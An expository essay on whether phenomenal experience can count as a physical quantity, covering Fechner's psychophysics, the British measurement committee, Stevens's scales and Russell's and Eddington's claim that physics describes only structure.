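# Can consciousness be part of physics? The debate over phenomenal properties as physical quantities

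## What it would mean for experience to be part of physics

Physics describes the world using quantities, such as mass and electric charge, and laws that connect them. People, and presumably many other animals, have experiences that feel a certain way. Philosophers have long disputed how these feelings relate to physical quantities, and some physicists have joined the debate. The feelings might already be part of the physical description under another name, they might be missing from it but possible to add, or they might have no place in it.

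Physicists can measure an electron's charge, use it to predict how strongly the electron will repel another, and check the prediction. Now suppose a woman wakes with her arm bent beneath her, and it aches. A physiologist can describe the pressure on the tissue, the signals running up the nerves, the activity in the brain and the movement that frees the arm. The ache itself, the way it feels to her, is not named on that list. Is it one of the listed items under another description, an item missing from the list, or something that no such list could include?

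### The ache

Philosophers call the way the ache feels a phenomenal property, which is a property that a state has by virtue of what it is like to be in it. The phrase "what it is like" comes from a 1974 paper by the philosopher Thomas Nagel. As Hedda Hassel Mørch explains in *Non-physicalist Theories of Consciousness* (2023), Nagel meant that there is some way the state feels to whoever is in it, not that it resembles something else, as an ache might resemble a cramp.

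A phenomenal property is different from a property of the thing a person perceives, though the two are easy to confuse. An apple is red even in an empty room, because its redness consists in which wavelengths its skin reflects. The red of someone's experience can occur in a dream, with no apple nearby. Likewise, the pressure on the woman's arm is distinct from the ache she feels. The word "pain" can also mean whatever alerts a creature to damage and makes it try to avoid more. Whether the feeling is anything more than this function is disputed, so the definition should leave the question open. The philosopher David Chalmers keeps his definition minimal for that reason in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature* (2002). On his usage, saying that the ache has phenomenal properties leaves open whether they belong to the state itself or consist in its relations to other things.

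### The charge

The international vocabulary of measurement, the JCGM's *VIM3*, defines a quantity as a property with a magnitude that people can express as "a number and a reference", where the reference is usually a unit. NIST, the US standards agency, treats the value of a quantity as the number multiplied by the unit. Under the current definition of the coulomb, the electron's charge is exactly −1.602176634 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulomb. If we use the size of that charge as the unit instead, the number becomes −1. The electron is the same in both cases, because the number only compares its charge with the chosen unit.

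What the charge does is the business of a law. In 1785 the French physicist Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published measurements of the force between charged balls, which he had obtained from the twist they gave to a thin thread. Coulomb's law for two charges at rest is

F = k · q₁q₂ / r²

where F is the force, q₁ and q₂ are the charges, r is the distance between them and k is a constant that depends on the choice of units. Like charges repel and unlike charges attract. Two electrons one ten-billionth of a metre apart, roughly the width of an atom, repel each other with a force of about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ newton. Double the distance and the force falls to a quarter.

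A physical quantity, then, comes in magnitudes, has a unit and appears in the laws of physics. The JCGM's definition is wider, because it allows the reference to be a measuring procedure instead of a unit. One of its examples is Rockwell hardness, which engineers measure with a standard test that presses a point into metal. Painfulness might therefore be a quantity of some sort, since pains come in degrees and patients can score them from one to ten. But it would not be a *physical* quantity in the sense used here, because no accepted law of physics has a term for it.

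### Role and filler

A ball has a disposition to roll when pushed, and it has that disposition because it is round. The disposition is a role, something the ball tends to do, and its roundness fills that role. The two properties are different, because a barrel also rolls, at least in one direction, but has a different shape.

In Coulomb's law, the role of charge is to attract or repel other charges with a certain force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russellian Monism* reports a common view that physics describes what mass and charge do but not what they are. Philosophers who think that something must fill such roles call the fillers quiddities.

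A ball is round because of how its parts are arranged, so a physicist can describe what fills the role of roundness as easily as the role itself. The comparison with charge is imperfect, because an electron has no known parts whose arrangement could fill that role. It still makes sense to ask what, if anything, fills it. Some philosophers conclude that nothing does, and that physics at its most basic level contains only roles. Others find it hard to believe that a world could consist of roles with nothing filling them.

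### Physicalism, causal closure and the fundamental

Physicalism is the thesis that everything concrete is physical or is wholly fixed by what is physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) explains this fixing with an example from the philosopher David Lewis. The dots in a printed picture determine whether it is symmetrical or cluttered, so no two pictures could differ in symmetry without differing somewhere in their dots. If physicalism is true, the physical facts fix the ache as the dots fix the symmetry, so an exact physical copy of our world would have the same ache in it. Most physicalists make the slightly stronger claim that the ache is nothing over and above the physical facts, since one thing can fix another of a quite different nature.

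"Physical" is hard to define, though. If it means what current physics describes, physicalism is almost certainly false, because current physics is incomplete and its two main theories, quantum mechanics and relativity, conflict. If it means whatever a finished physics will describe, physicalism excludes nothing, since a finished physics might include souls. This problem is called Hempel's dilemma, after the philosopher Carl Hempel. As a compromise, Mørch defines the physical as what a finished physics would describe, provided that it is roughly continuous with present physics and does not take consciousness as basic. Chalmers instead distinguishes a narrow and a broad sense of the word. On Mørch's definition, if physicists added experience to their basic quantities, experience would be part of physics but physicalism would be false.

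Causal closure is the thesis that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. The woman's arm moves because her muscles contracted. They contracted because an electrical signal reached them from the brain. The brain sent the signal because neurons had released transmitters to one another, and they did so because the bent arm had stimulated its nerves. According to the thesis, one can trace this chain back as far as one likes without finding a gap that something non-physical has to fill. Truly random events, which quantum mechanics may involve, are consistent with the thesis because they have no cause.

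A thing is fundamental, in the sense used here, when it does not depend on anything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fundamentality* (2018) gives the unit negative charge of electrons as a candidate. A ball's roundness is not fundamental, since it depends on the arrangement of the ball's parts. Physicists do not explain a fundamental quantity by anything simpler, but they can still have a detailed theory of it. Coulomb's law, for example, is part of the theory of charge.

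### Four answers

*The ache is something physics already describes.* According to the identity theory, pain is a kind of neural activity; the standard example is the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre. Functionalists instead identify pain with the role this activity plays in humans, which some other process might play in a very different animal. The physicist Sean Carroll defends a view of this kind in *The Zombie Argument for Physicalism (Contra Panpsychism)* (2021), on his blog Preposterous Universe. He holds that talk of consciousness is a successful way of describing people and other organisms, and that it corresponds to things that happen at deeper levels, which can be described without the notion of consciousness. *Consciousness as a State of Matter* (2014) starts from a similar assumption and asks which physical property distinguishes conscious arrangements of particles, such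 as a brain, from unconscious ones, such as a pillow. If this answer is right, physicists need no new basic quantity, and the ache belongs to physics much as the roundness of a ball does.

*The ache comes from whatever fills the roles.* Physicists can describe the roles that mass and charge play, but their methods may never reveal what fills those roles. Perhaps the fillers are phenomenal. Chalmers explores this idea in *Panpsychism and Panprotopsychism* (2013) and notes that because mass comes in amounts, its filler would have to be a "phenomenal quantity" that comes in amounts too. This view changes the account of what the equations are about, but not the equations or their predictions. Chalmers expects that a particle's experience, if it has one, would be far simpler than a human experience of red. Some who favour this answer think that the fillers have no feel themselves and yield feelings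 only when they combine in the right way.

*The ache involves a further quantity with laws of its own.* In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), Chalmers pointed to a precedent. Nineteenth-century physicists failed to explain electromagnetic processes mechanically, so James Clerk Maxwell and others added charge and electromagnetic forces as fundamental. Chalmers suggested that scientists likewise treat experience as fundamental, alongside mass, charge and space-time, a position he named naturalistic dualism. New basic laws would connect experience with the rest of physics, and they would yield the woman's experience from a description of her nervous system. In Chalmers's version, these laws leave the motion of matter unchanged. In others, experience also affects matter, which would bring it closer to an ordinary physical quantity. According to *Consciousness as a State of Matter*,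 a soul that moved particles would be one more entity able to exert forces, and physicists could work out its laws as they have for new fields.

*The ache is no part of physics.* On this view the ache is real, but no physical theory will ever contain it, whatever quantities physicists add. One reason is that different people can inspect the same nerve, but only the woman has the ache, so a measurement of it can't be checked against someone else's in the usual way. This view is not sharply separate from the view that the ache is a further quantity with its own laws. Chalmers describes his laws as a supplement to physical theory, and someone who reserves the word "physics" for the theory without the supplement could accept everything he proposes and still say that experience lies outside physics. A few philosophers go further and deny that there is any felt ache beyond the functions a physiologist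 can study. They belong with the identity theorists and functionalists, since they think that physics omits nothing.

### Why the question is hard

The difficulty comes from two lines of thought that are each persuasive and that point in opposite directions.

A physical description seems to omit experience. Even given the position and charge of every particle in the woman's body, along with all the laws, it still seems coherent to suppose that everything happens just as described and nothing hurts. Chalmers's explanation is that physical descriptions cover only structure and dynamics, meaning how things are related and how those relations change, and that from such facts one can deduce only more facts of the same sort. How an ache feels does not seem to be a fact of that sort. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) makes the related point that, given present knowledge,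 it is logically consistent to imagine a universe with the same material history in which experiences are different or absent. If such a universe is really possible, and not just imaginable, the physical facts do not determine the ache and physicalism is false.

The woman would say that the ache made her arm move. But by causal closure, the movement also had a sufficient physical cause in her nerves and muscles. If the ache is something besides that cause, then either it did nothing, or the movement had two causes, each sufficient alone, and the same is true whenever anyone acts on a feeling. Few people like either option, so it seems that the ache is physical after all. In Mørch's judgement, the best evidence for closure is physiological: researchers have looked closely at the brain and the rest of the body and found no sign of a non-physical force. They have not traced every event there,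 so the evidence is strong but incomplete.

Chalmers calls the result a standoff, and the four answers try to escape it in different ways. Physicalists can say that a world without the ache is inconceivable if one thinks hard enough, or that we can conceive of things that are not possible. Those who think the ache is something extra can deny closure, which most physicists expect to hold, or accept that pain never causes anyone to move. Those who appeal to whatever fills the physical roles say that both arguments use the word "physical" too loosely. On their view, the imagined painless copy reproduces only the roles, and the full cause of the movement includes whatever fills them.

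In the late nineteenth century the psychologist William James argued that experience must have effects, since otherwise it would be a strange coincidence that harmful things tend to hurt and useful ones tend to please. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* accepts his argument. It also grants that known physics describes the motions of living creatures very well, with no dramatic anomalies, so any effect of experience on matter would have to be very subtle. The paper describes a continuing struggle even to sketch a theory that would give experience such an effect and explain why experience suits our needs so well.

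## Early attempts to measure sensation, 1860 to 1946

A patient can score an ache from one to ten, but nobody knows whether the step from three to four is the same size as the step from eight to nine, so the scores do little more than rank aches by strength. In 1860 the German physicist and philosopher Gustav Theodor Fechner, in *Elements of Psychophysics*, proposed a unit and a zero for the strength of a sensation, and an equation relating that strength to the weight, light or sound that produced it.

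### Fechner's motive

Fechner believed that mind and matter are two appearances of one reality. He compared them to the two sides of a circle, which looks concave from inside and convex from outside. If every mental event has a physical counterpart in this way, it is reasonable to look for an exact rule linking the two.

Historians disagree over how much this belief drove the experiments. According to *Epistemic circularity and measurement validity in quantitative psychology* (Luchetti, 2024), some describe them as an attempt to give the doctrine scientific support, while others stress how well they fit Fechner's general view of science. Either way, Fechner had planned an exact science of body and mind before he knew of the results he built it on.

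Fechner most wanted to find a law relating sensation to activity in the nervous system. He called the study of this relation inner psychophysics. Nobody at the time could observe that activity closely enough, so he studied outer psychophysics, the relation between a sensation and the stimulus outside the body, and hoped to work inwards from there.

### From Weber's fraction to a logarithm

In the 1830s the physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber had found that people compare weights by ratio. A skilled observer who could just tell 29 ounces from 30 could also just tell 29 drams from 30 drams, although a dram is a much smaller unit. The smallest change that a person can detect is called the just noticeable difference. Weber's law is that this difference is a fixed fraction of the stimulus:

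ΔR = c · R

Here R is the stimulus, ΔR is the just noticeable difference and c is the Weber fraction, a constant that differs from one sense to another. Suppose that c is 0.02 for lifted weights. Someone holding 100 grams will notice an extra 2 grams, but someone holding 200 grams will need an extra 4 grams to notice a difference.

So far the law concerns only weights and what people can tell apart. The next step is to assume that every just noticeable difference adds the same amount to the sensation, and that these amounts add up as centimetres do. The just noticeable difference then serves as a unit, and one can count how many units separate two sensations.

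Starting from 100 grams, the first step leads to 102 grams, the second to 104.04 and the third to about 106.12. After n steps the weight is 100 × 1.02ⁿ grams. It reaches 200 grams when 1.02ⁿ = 2, so

n = log 2 / log 1.02 ≈ 35

Another 35 steps lead from 200 to 400 grams. By contrast, going from 200 to 300 grams, which adds the same 100 grams as before, takes only about 20 steps. Equal ratios of weight therefore produce equal differences in sensation, which is how a logarithm behaves. In general

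S = k · log(R / R₀)

where S is the strength of the sensation, k depends on the choice of units, and R₀ is the threshold, the weakest stimulus that a person can feel. At the threshold the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the sensation vanishes. This is Fechner's law.

Fechner himself derived the logarithmic law slightly differently, by writing the equation dS = k · dR/R for very small increments and integrating it. The mathematical psychologists Dzhafarov and Colonius point out that neither of the two derivations in his book uses just noticeable differences, and that he regarded counting them as an approximation for small Weber fractions. With a Weber fraction of 0.02, the equation gives 34.7 steps between 100 and 200 grams, and counting gives 35. With a fraction of 0.5, the figures would be 1.4 and 1.7.

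The formula has an odd consequence. Below the threshold the logarithm is negative, and Fechner took the negative values to stand for unconscious sensations.

Fechner knew that Weber's law fails in some conditions, and he compared it with Kepler's laws, which astronomers use even though planets deviate from them a little. He suspected that the failures arise between the stimulus and the nervous system. If so, the strength of a sensation would follow the logarithm of the nervous activity without exception, and this law would be as basic for mind and body as the law of gravity is for the planets. He admitted that this was an expectation others would have to verify.

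### Whether a strong sensation contains weak ones

The most damaging criticism concerned the assumption that steps of sensation are equal and can be added. In an 1882 essay, the German physiologist Johannes von Kries objected that a strong sensation does not contain several weak ones. A 200-gram weight can be cut into two 100-gram weights, but a loud sound, as someone hears it, contains no soft sounds that could be taken out and counted. It is also unclear what it would mean for the step between two faint sensations to equal the step between two strong ones, since the steps feel different. Von Kries concluded that the equality had to be set by convention. Until that was done, disputes over whether sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus were only about words.

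The French philosopher Henri Bergson raised a similar difficulty in *Time and Free Will*. When we call one body larger than another, we mean that it takes up enough space to contain the smaller one. Bergson asked how a more intense sensation could contain a less intense one.

The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson later made fun of this kind of argument. By the same reasoning, he wrote, one mountain could not be twice as high as another, because nobody can subtract the lower one and climb what is left. This is a good reply to the claim that a quantity must be divisible into parts. It is a weaker reply to von Kries, who was asking for a check on sensations like the one surveyors use to tell whether two stretches of a mountainside are equally high.

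Fechner answered that the observer makes the check. In his last paper on the subject, *My own viewpoint on mental measurement* (1887), he held that all measurement consists of adding up magnitudes that someone judges to be equal. He allowed that one could find equal steps in other ways too, for example by asking people to choose a sensation midway between two others. Measuring sensation therefore required the observer's judgement but not Weber's law.

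### The British committee, 1932 to 1940

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to report on "quantitative estimates of sensory events", that is, on whether sensation can be measured. Its 19 members came from the Association's sections for mathematics and physics and for psychology. The physicists included Norman Campbell, John Guild and Allan Ferguson, who chaired the committee. The psychologists included Charles Myers, William Brown and Frederic Bartlett.

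*Norman Campbell's Theory of Fundamental Measurement*, by the psychologist Thomas Whelan Reese (1943), explains in detail Campbell's theory of what measurement requires. The first requirement is order. If A is greater than B and B is greater than C, then A must be greater than C, and things that are equal must behave alike in every comparison. Hardness fails this requirement when geologists test it by whether one mineral scratches another, because some pairs of minerals that cannot scratch each other differ in their power to scratch a third. Campbell concluded that hardness, defined this way, is not a magnitude.

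The second requirement is an operation that works like addition. For length, the operation is laying rods end to end, and for weight it is putting objects in the same pan of a balance. Two rods laid end to end must be longer than either alone, the total must not depend on which comes first, and replacing one rod with an equal rod must make no difference. Only experiment can show whether an operation meets these conditions. If it does, we can assign 1 to one rod and find another equal to it. We can then assign 2 to any rod as long as the two laid end to end, so the number is based on a physical operation.

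Campbell accepted that some magnitudes can be measured without being additive, because they can be calculated from others that are. Combining two equal portions of a liquid does not double its density, but density is mass divided by volume, and both of those can be added. The resulting order also matches an independent test, in which the less dense of two liquids floats on the other.

Sensations seemed to satisfy neither pattern. Putting a second weight in someone's hand adds the weights, but whether it also adds the sensations is the question in dispute. Campbell would have accepted that two sounds can be physically combined by playing one to each ear, and two lights by shining them on the same surface. But the results would still have to obey the rules of addition, and Reese reports that the brightness of lights does not always obey them.

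The psychologist R. J. Bartlett replied that Campbell's conclusion followed if one granted his premises, in particular that addition must mean physically putting equal things together. Reese questioned that premise. He argued that one can show that two beans and two beans make four even if two are in London and two in New York. On his view, the operation has to obey the rules but need not bring anything together. Temperature was also awkward for the physicists, who use thermometers although nobody can add temperatures as one adds lengths. Guild answered that temperature is not measurable in the strict sense. Physicists stipulate that equal expansions of mercury stand for equal rises in temperature, and this defines the scale. He would not extend the word "measurement" to the psychologists' methods, saying that to do so "merely debases the coinage of verbal intercourse".

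The committee reported in 1938 without reaching agreement, obtained another year, and was still divided when it published its final report in 1940. One member held that any law relating the intensity of sensation to that of the stimulus was meaningless until someone explained what it would mean to add sensations. Some members, perhaps all, conceded that new facts might change their minds, but said that no method then in general use could establish such facts. Accounts differ on how the members were divided. BAMΞ's *Measurement Theory Sprint*, a 2026 programme of workshops and talks by a German research group, describes a majority around Campbell that rejected the psychologists' claims. The American psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, reported views spread widely between two extremes, but he was not neutral, since the committee had used his scale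 of loudness as its test case.

### Stevens's four scales

Stevens thought that the committee had been arguing about the meaning of the word "measurement". He proposed to use it for any assignment of numerals to things according to a consistent rule, and to ask in each case what kind of measurement it was. He distinguished four kinds of scale by what people must be able to establish about the things being measured, and by how far one can change the numbers without losing information.

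| Scale | What people must be able to establish | Permitted changes to the numbers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | whether two things are the same | any exchange of labels | numbers on football players |
| Ordinal | also which of two is greater | any change that keeps the order | hardness of minerals |
| Interval | also whether two differences are equal | multiplying by a constant and adding another | temperature in Celsius |
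| Ratio | also whether two ratios are equal | multiplying by a constant | length, weight |

It makes no sense to say that 20 degrees Celsius is twice as hot as 10, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Length, like most physical quantities, has a ratio scale, so two metres is twice one metre in any unit. Stevens argued that ratio scales do not depend on addition. He wrote that one could make a full set of standard weights with three suitably built balances, without putting two weights in the same pan.

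Stevens also classed loudness as a ratio scale. Experimenters had built his loudness scale, whose unit is the sone, by asking listeners to judge the ratio between the loudness of two tones and assigning numbers to match. Stevens's classification relied on trusting these judgements of ratios. If one trusts only listeners' judgements of which sound is louder, the scale is ordinal, and if one also trusts their judgements of equal differences, it is an interval scale.

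As Luchetti recounts, Stevens compared steps of just noticeable difference with judgements such as "half as heavy" or "twice as loud" and found that the steps are not all equal, which counted against Fechner. He later replaced Fechner's logarithm with a power law, S = k · Rᵃ, in which the exponent a depends on the sense. Under this law, doubling the stimulus always multiplies the sensation by the same factor, whereas under Fechner's law it always adds the same amount. But the comparison refutes Fechner only if people's ratio judgements are better evidence than his equal steps, and both rest on observers' reports of their sensations.

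### Tests of the ratio scale

Later researchers have looked for ways to check ratio judgements. In 1996 the mathematical psychologist Louis Narens showed that if people judge on an internal ratio scale, the order of two adjustments should not matter. Doubling a sound's loudness and then tripling the result should produce the same loudness as tripling first and then doubling.

Ellermeier and Kattner (2026), in *Cross-modal and intra-modal commutativity of magnitude productions*, tried this with 13 people, who adjusted bursts of noise and the brightness of a square on a screen. When they stayed within one sense, only 2 of 26 tests showed that the order mattered, about as many as chance alone would produce at the 10 per cent significance level the researchers used. Still, only 10 of the 26 clearly supported the rule. Participants also worked across the senses, for example by making the sound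 twice as loud as the light was bright, and here 9 of 26 tests showed that order mattered. Doubling and tripling by way of the other sense also often led to a different setting, usually a lower one, than doing so within one sense.

Ellermeier and Kattner suggest that people use different reference points for the two tasks, which would be compatible with a single internal scale. They may be right, but a theory with several adjustable reference points is also easier to fit to untidy results. Earlier experiments had shown that doubling and then tripling often gives a different result from multiplying by six in one step. So even if the internal scale is a ratio scale, the "two" and "three" in the instructions do not work as ordinary numbers. *Tests of the abilities to judge ratios* (2019) is more sceptical, suggesting that people can generally judge ratios of extent, such as size, but not of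 intensity.

The results across the senses matter for Jorge Morales's proposal, in *Mental Strength* (2023), that all conscious experiences share one phenomenal magnitude, which explains how intense each one feels. If he is right, one might expect people to be able to compare a sound with a light on a common scale, but the evidence that they can is mixed.

Others think the attempt to measure sensation went wrong with Stevens. Jana Uher argues in *Psychology's Questionable Research Fundamentals (QRFs)* (2025) that mental phenomena cannot be joined as rods can, so they fail the test of additivity, and that Stevens's definition merely cut psychology off from what physicists mean by measurement. By contrast, BAMΞ holds that scientists can already measure consciousness, but concedes that they have no theory of measurement to support and unify their methods.

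### Measurable, but physical?

If the optimists are right, loudness as people hear it has a true ratio scale, with magnitudes and a unit, the sone. Like painfulness, though, it would still have no place in the laws of physics. Fechner's comparison with gravity fails here because the law of gravity includes mass as a cause of motion in other things, whereas his law includes sensation only as a result.

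The experiments also leave open what the scale measures. Given causal closure, a physical copy of a participant would produce settings that fit the same equation even if it heard nothing. An identity theorist can read the equation as relating the stimulus to a brain process that is identical to the sensation. A dualist can read it as relating the stimulus to something beyond the brain process, and Fechner read it as relating two sides of one thing.

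Failure to find a ratio scale for sensation would not show that sensation is nonphysical. Scratch tests only rank minerals roughly by hardness, but hardness is still a physical property.

The history of temperature suggests what would count as progress in measuring sensation. Guild was right that the mercury scale rests on a stipulation. But in 1848 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the theory of heat engines to define a scale that does not depend on mercury or any other substance, and temperature now appears throughout the laws of thermodynamics. Sensation has no comparable theory, so von Kries's complaint about convention still applies. Even such a theory, though, would give only relations between sensation and other quantities. On Campbell's account the same is true of length and weight, since their numbers represent only the relations that people have found by comparing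 and combining things.

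## Russell, Eddington and the claim that physics describes only structure, 1904 to 1948

If the numbers in physics describe only how things compare and combine, someone could know every number that applies to a brain without knowing the nature of the thing they describe. In the 1920s the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the astronomer Arthur Eddington, both British, suggested that experience is part of what the numbers leave out. Russell came to this idea through neutral monism, the view that minds and bodies both consist of basic constituents that are neither mental nor physical.

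### One element in two groups

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Neutral Monism* (2005) traces neutral monism to Ernst Mach, William James and Russell. Mach, an Austrian physicist who also did research on the senses, wanted one framework for both subjects. He began with the simple components of experience, such as colours, sounds and pressures, and called them elements. In 1886 he wrote that a colour is a physical object when we study how it depends on the light source, the temperature or other colours, and a sensation when we study how it depends on the retina. He held that the two kinds of study differ only in the direction of the research.

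Mach thought that bodies and selves are groups of elements that stay together for a while, and he called them "provisional fictions" that are economical to keep using. On this view, the woman's ache is one element, which a physiologist relates to the pressure on her arm and a psychologist relates to her memories and worries.

In his 1904 essay *Does "Consciousness" Exist?*, James used the room where the reader is sitting to explain how the same room can be both in a mind and in a house. The room the reader sees is one episode in a series of that person's feelings and thoughts. It is also part of the history of the house, which began with the carpenters and may end with a fire. James compared the room to a point that lies on two lines because they cross there.

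James gave the name "pure experience" to what lies where the two series cross. In itself it is neither mental nor physical, and it becomes one or the other according to the series in which we place it. The two series differ in what happens in them, since a real fire burns sticks and an imagined one does not. James concluded that consciousness is not a further ingredient or a transparent medium in which things appear. He also tried to explain how thoughts refer to things without a special mental power. On his account, a thought is about Memorial Hall, a building at Harvard, because it can lead the thinker through further experiences to the hall itself.

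Russell spent years criticising this doctrine before he adopted it in 1918. He had believed that hearing a noise involves both the noise and an act of hearing it, and the act seemed purely mental. Then he decided that when he looked inward he could find only one thing, which he could call either a noise or the hearing of a noise. In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921) he treated a table as, roughly, the set of all the aspects it has from different points of view. The brown shape that someone sees from the doorway belongs both to that set and to another, which contains the other things that this person sees, remembers and feels.

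Critics have doubted whether Russell's elements are really neutral. Russell used two tests of neutrality. An element passes the first if it is neither mental nor physical in itself, and the second if it obeys both the laws of physics and those of psychology, such as the law that ideas which have occurred together tend to recall each other. Sensations pass the second test, but mental images seemed to obey only psychological laws, which would make them purely mental. Russell admitted to "a certain dualism, perhaps not ultimate", and some commentators have classed him as a dualist.

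A broader worry is that colours, noises and aches are experiences, so a world made of them would be entirely mental. Russell replied that a noise is not mental in itself, because it is not about anything. He also thought that most elements are never part of anyone's experience. The reply works if states are mental because they are about something. It works less well if they are mental because of how they feel, and an ache that nobody feels is harder to imagine than a table that nobody sees.

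### Russell's argument of 1927

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Russell started from a problem about evidence. When people see an eclipse that astronomers predicted, this supports the astronomers' theory, but the theory is about the sun and the moon and includes nothing about anyone seeing them. Russell wanted an interpretation of physics that gives perceptions, which he called percepts, a place in the world that physics describes.

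Russell assumed that percepts have causes outside the perceiver. When several people look at a table from different sides, their views fit together by the laws of perspective, as if arranged around a centre. Russell inferred that the arrangement continues in places where nobody is looking. The mathematician Max Newman, in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), compared this to treating small patches of a white screen so that parts of a red pattern appear. If the visible parts fit a set of circles, one may reasonably conclude that complete circles run across the screen. Russell granted that such an inference is not a proof, because someone who believed that only his own percepts exist could make all the same predictions.

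To learn more about the causes of percepts, Russell used the principle that different effects have different causes. If someone sees red and green side by side, the two stimuli must differ in some way. Applied to everything a person perceives, the principle implies that the pattern of differences among percepts recurs among their causes.

Russell took an exact definition of structure from mathematical logic. Two relations have the same structure if the things they relate can be paired off, one to one, so that two things stand in the first relation exactly when their partners stand in the second. An accurate map has the structure of the region it represents, and a gramophone record has the structure of the music. The notes C, D and E in the middle of a piano give another example. Their strings vibrate about 262, 294 and 330 times a second, and each note, as someone hears it, can be paired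 with its rate of vibration. One note sounds higher than another exactly when its rate is faster, so "sounds higher than" and "is faster than" have the same structure here, even though a heard pitch may be nothing like a rate of vibration.

The principle that different percepts have different causes does not hold in reverse. As Landini notes in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* (2018), many different causes can produce the same percept, and even a powerful telescope merges countless events on the sun. The causes therefore have at least as much structure as the percepts, and usually more. Physicists infer the additional structure from general laws, for instance when a microscope reveals a difference between two things that look alike to the naked eye.

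In this way we can infer only what Russell called logical properties. If A sounds higher than B and B higher than C, then A sounds higher than C, and the corresponding relation among the causes of the sounds must follow the same rule. But we cannot infer what that relation is like. Russell applied the point to space as well. The direction in which someone sees a star corresponds to a direction in physical space, but the two need not have anything else in common. He concluded that the point also applied to time, because we infer the order of past events from what we remember now. Time had seemed different because people assume that the time between two percepts is the time that physicists measure. On this account, physics is mathematical because we can infer only mathematical properties from perception.

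Russell located percepts by their place in a causal sequence. Light travels from a lamp to someone's eye, a signal passes along the optic nerve to the brain, and the person sees the lamp and then reaches for the switch. The seeing comes between the signal's arrival in the brain and the reaching, so Russell placed it inside the head. Mach and James had both rejected the idea that percepts are in the head, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Neutral Monism*, James dismissed it in a footnote as "not seriously defensible". Russell's view led him to say that a physiologist who looks at a patient's brain sees part of his own. The physiologist still examines the patient's brain, but through its effect on his own brain.

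If percepts are events in brains, they belong to the physical world, and they are the only part of it that we know, in Russell's words, "otherwise than abstractly". A neuroscientist could describe the structure of what happens in the brain of the woman with the aching arm, while she knows what one of those events is like. Her knowledge is compatible with the neuroscientist's description, which leaves open what qualities the events have. Russell summed up his view by saying that "matter is less material, and mind less mental, than is commonly supposed". He did not think of the brain as a lump of stuff in which the events take place. In his view an electron is a string of brief events connected by causal laws, and physicists do not need to guess that something permanent lies beneath them.

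The weakest step in Russell's argument is placing percepts in the head. A dualist could accept the causal order of events before and after the seeing and still deny that the seeing has a location. Russell's case is better understood as an appeal to economy. Some event must occur in the brain at that point anyway, and nothing physics reveals about it rules out its being the percept, so there is no need for two events. The dualist would have to add a second event, which brings back the conflict with causal closure.

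Other philosophers object to earlier steps in the argument. As Wishon explains in *Panpsychism, Panprotopsychism, and Neutral Monism*, many deny that we know ordinary objects only through their effects on us, and someone who thinks we simply see the table will not agree that we must infer it. Others accept that physics describes only structure but hold that structure is all there is.

Parts of the argument are much older. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz objected to René Descartes's claim that matter is nothing but extension. He argued that extension consists in relations among parts, and that these relations need something non-relational to support them. Immanuel Kant agreed that we find only relations in matter but denied that we could know much about what underlies them. Arthur Schopenhauer answered that each of us knows one instance of what underlies them from the inside, as will.

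### Eddington's pointer readings

Eddington reached a similar position by considering how physicists work. In his 1927 Edinburgh lectures, published as *The Nature of the Physical World* (1928), he said he was writing at two tables. One was the solid, coloured table he had always known. The other was mostly empty space, in which electric charges rushed about and struck the underside of his paper often enough to hold it up.

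He then described an examination question. An elephant of two tons slides down a grassy hillside with a slope of 60 degrees, and the candidate has to find how long it takes. The two tons are a reading on a weighing machine, and the 60 degrees are a reading of a plumb line against a protractor. The soft turf becomes a coefficient of friction. If the slope is L metres long, the coefficient is μ and g is the acceleration due to gravity, the time is

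t = √( 2L / (g · (sin 60° − μ · cos 60°)) )

On a 50-metre slope with a coefficient of friction of 0.2, the elephant takes about 3.6 seconds to slide down, which is a reading on a watch. Its two-ton mass cancels out, so the calculation includes even less about the elephant than Eddington suggested.

In Eddington's example of an elephant sliding down a hill, the thing that slides is not a number. He distinguished the image of the elephant in our minds, the instrument readings, and a counterpart in the external world whose nature he called inscrutable. He argued that physicists had stopped trying to describe this counterpart. Old textbooks defined mass as "quantity of matter" and then gave a method of measuring it that had nothing to do with the definition. Since Einstein, he said, physicists had defined each quantity by the operations that measure it.

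The definitions are circular, so following them further does not help. In the theory of relativity, gravitational potentials depend on intervals of space and time, which physicists measure with scales and clocks made of matter. Physicists describe matter by its mass, momentum and stress, which the theory expresses in terms of the potentials. Someone who did not already know what one of these things was could not learn it from the definitions.

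Eddington thought that we know more about our own brains than we can learn from physics. A physiologist could in principle take readings from his brain as from any other object, but Eddington knew from his own thoughts and feelings that these readings had a background of consciousness. Physics gave him no information about the background of other readings, so he saw no reason to suppose that it was quite different. He thought it rather silly to assume that it was something foreign to thought and then wonder where thought comes from. He concluded that "the stuff of the world is mind-stuff", though he added that this stuff is more general than individual minds. Wishon thinks it reasonable to read him as a panpsychist, someone who holds that at least some fundamental physical entities have phenomenal properties.

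Eddington's argument generalises from a single, unusual case, since the brain is where everyone expects to find consciousness. Finding it there gives little reason to expect it in all other matter. His best answer is that his rivals have not identified the intrinsic nature of any matter at all. That may be a reason to take his guess seriously, but it falls well short of showing that the guess is probable.

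Russell was more cautious than Eddington. He thought that we know the quality of our percepts but almost nothing about the quality of events outside our heads, which may or may not resemble percepts. He said that physics leaves quality out because no one can infer it from perception, whereas Eddington's reason was that physicists define their quantities by measurement and have no use for quality.

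Eddington also held that minds help to choose what physics is about, because people value permanence and so pick out lasting quantities such as mass from the many they could have constructed. He compared this to the way a traveller at sea notices the waves more than the water, although a wave is only a shape that passes from one portion of water to the next. He suspected that the laws of atoms and quanta might be different, and that in them physicists were finding something they had not put into nature themselves. Russell's argument does not depend on these claims.

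### Was Russell a Russellian monist?

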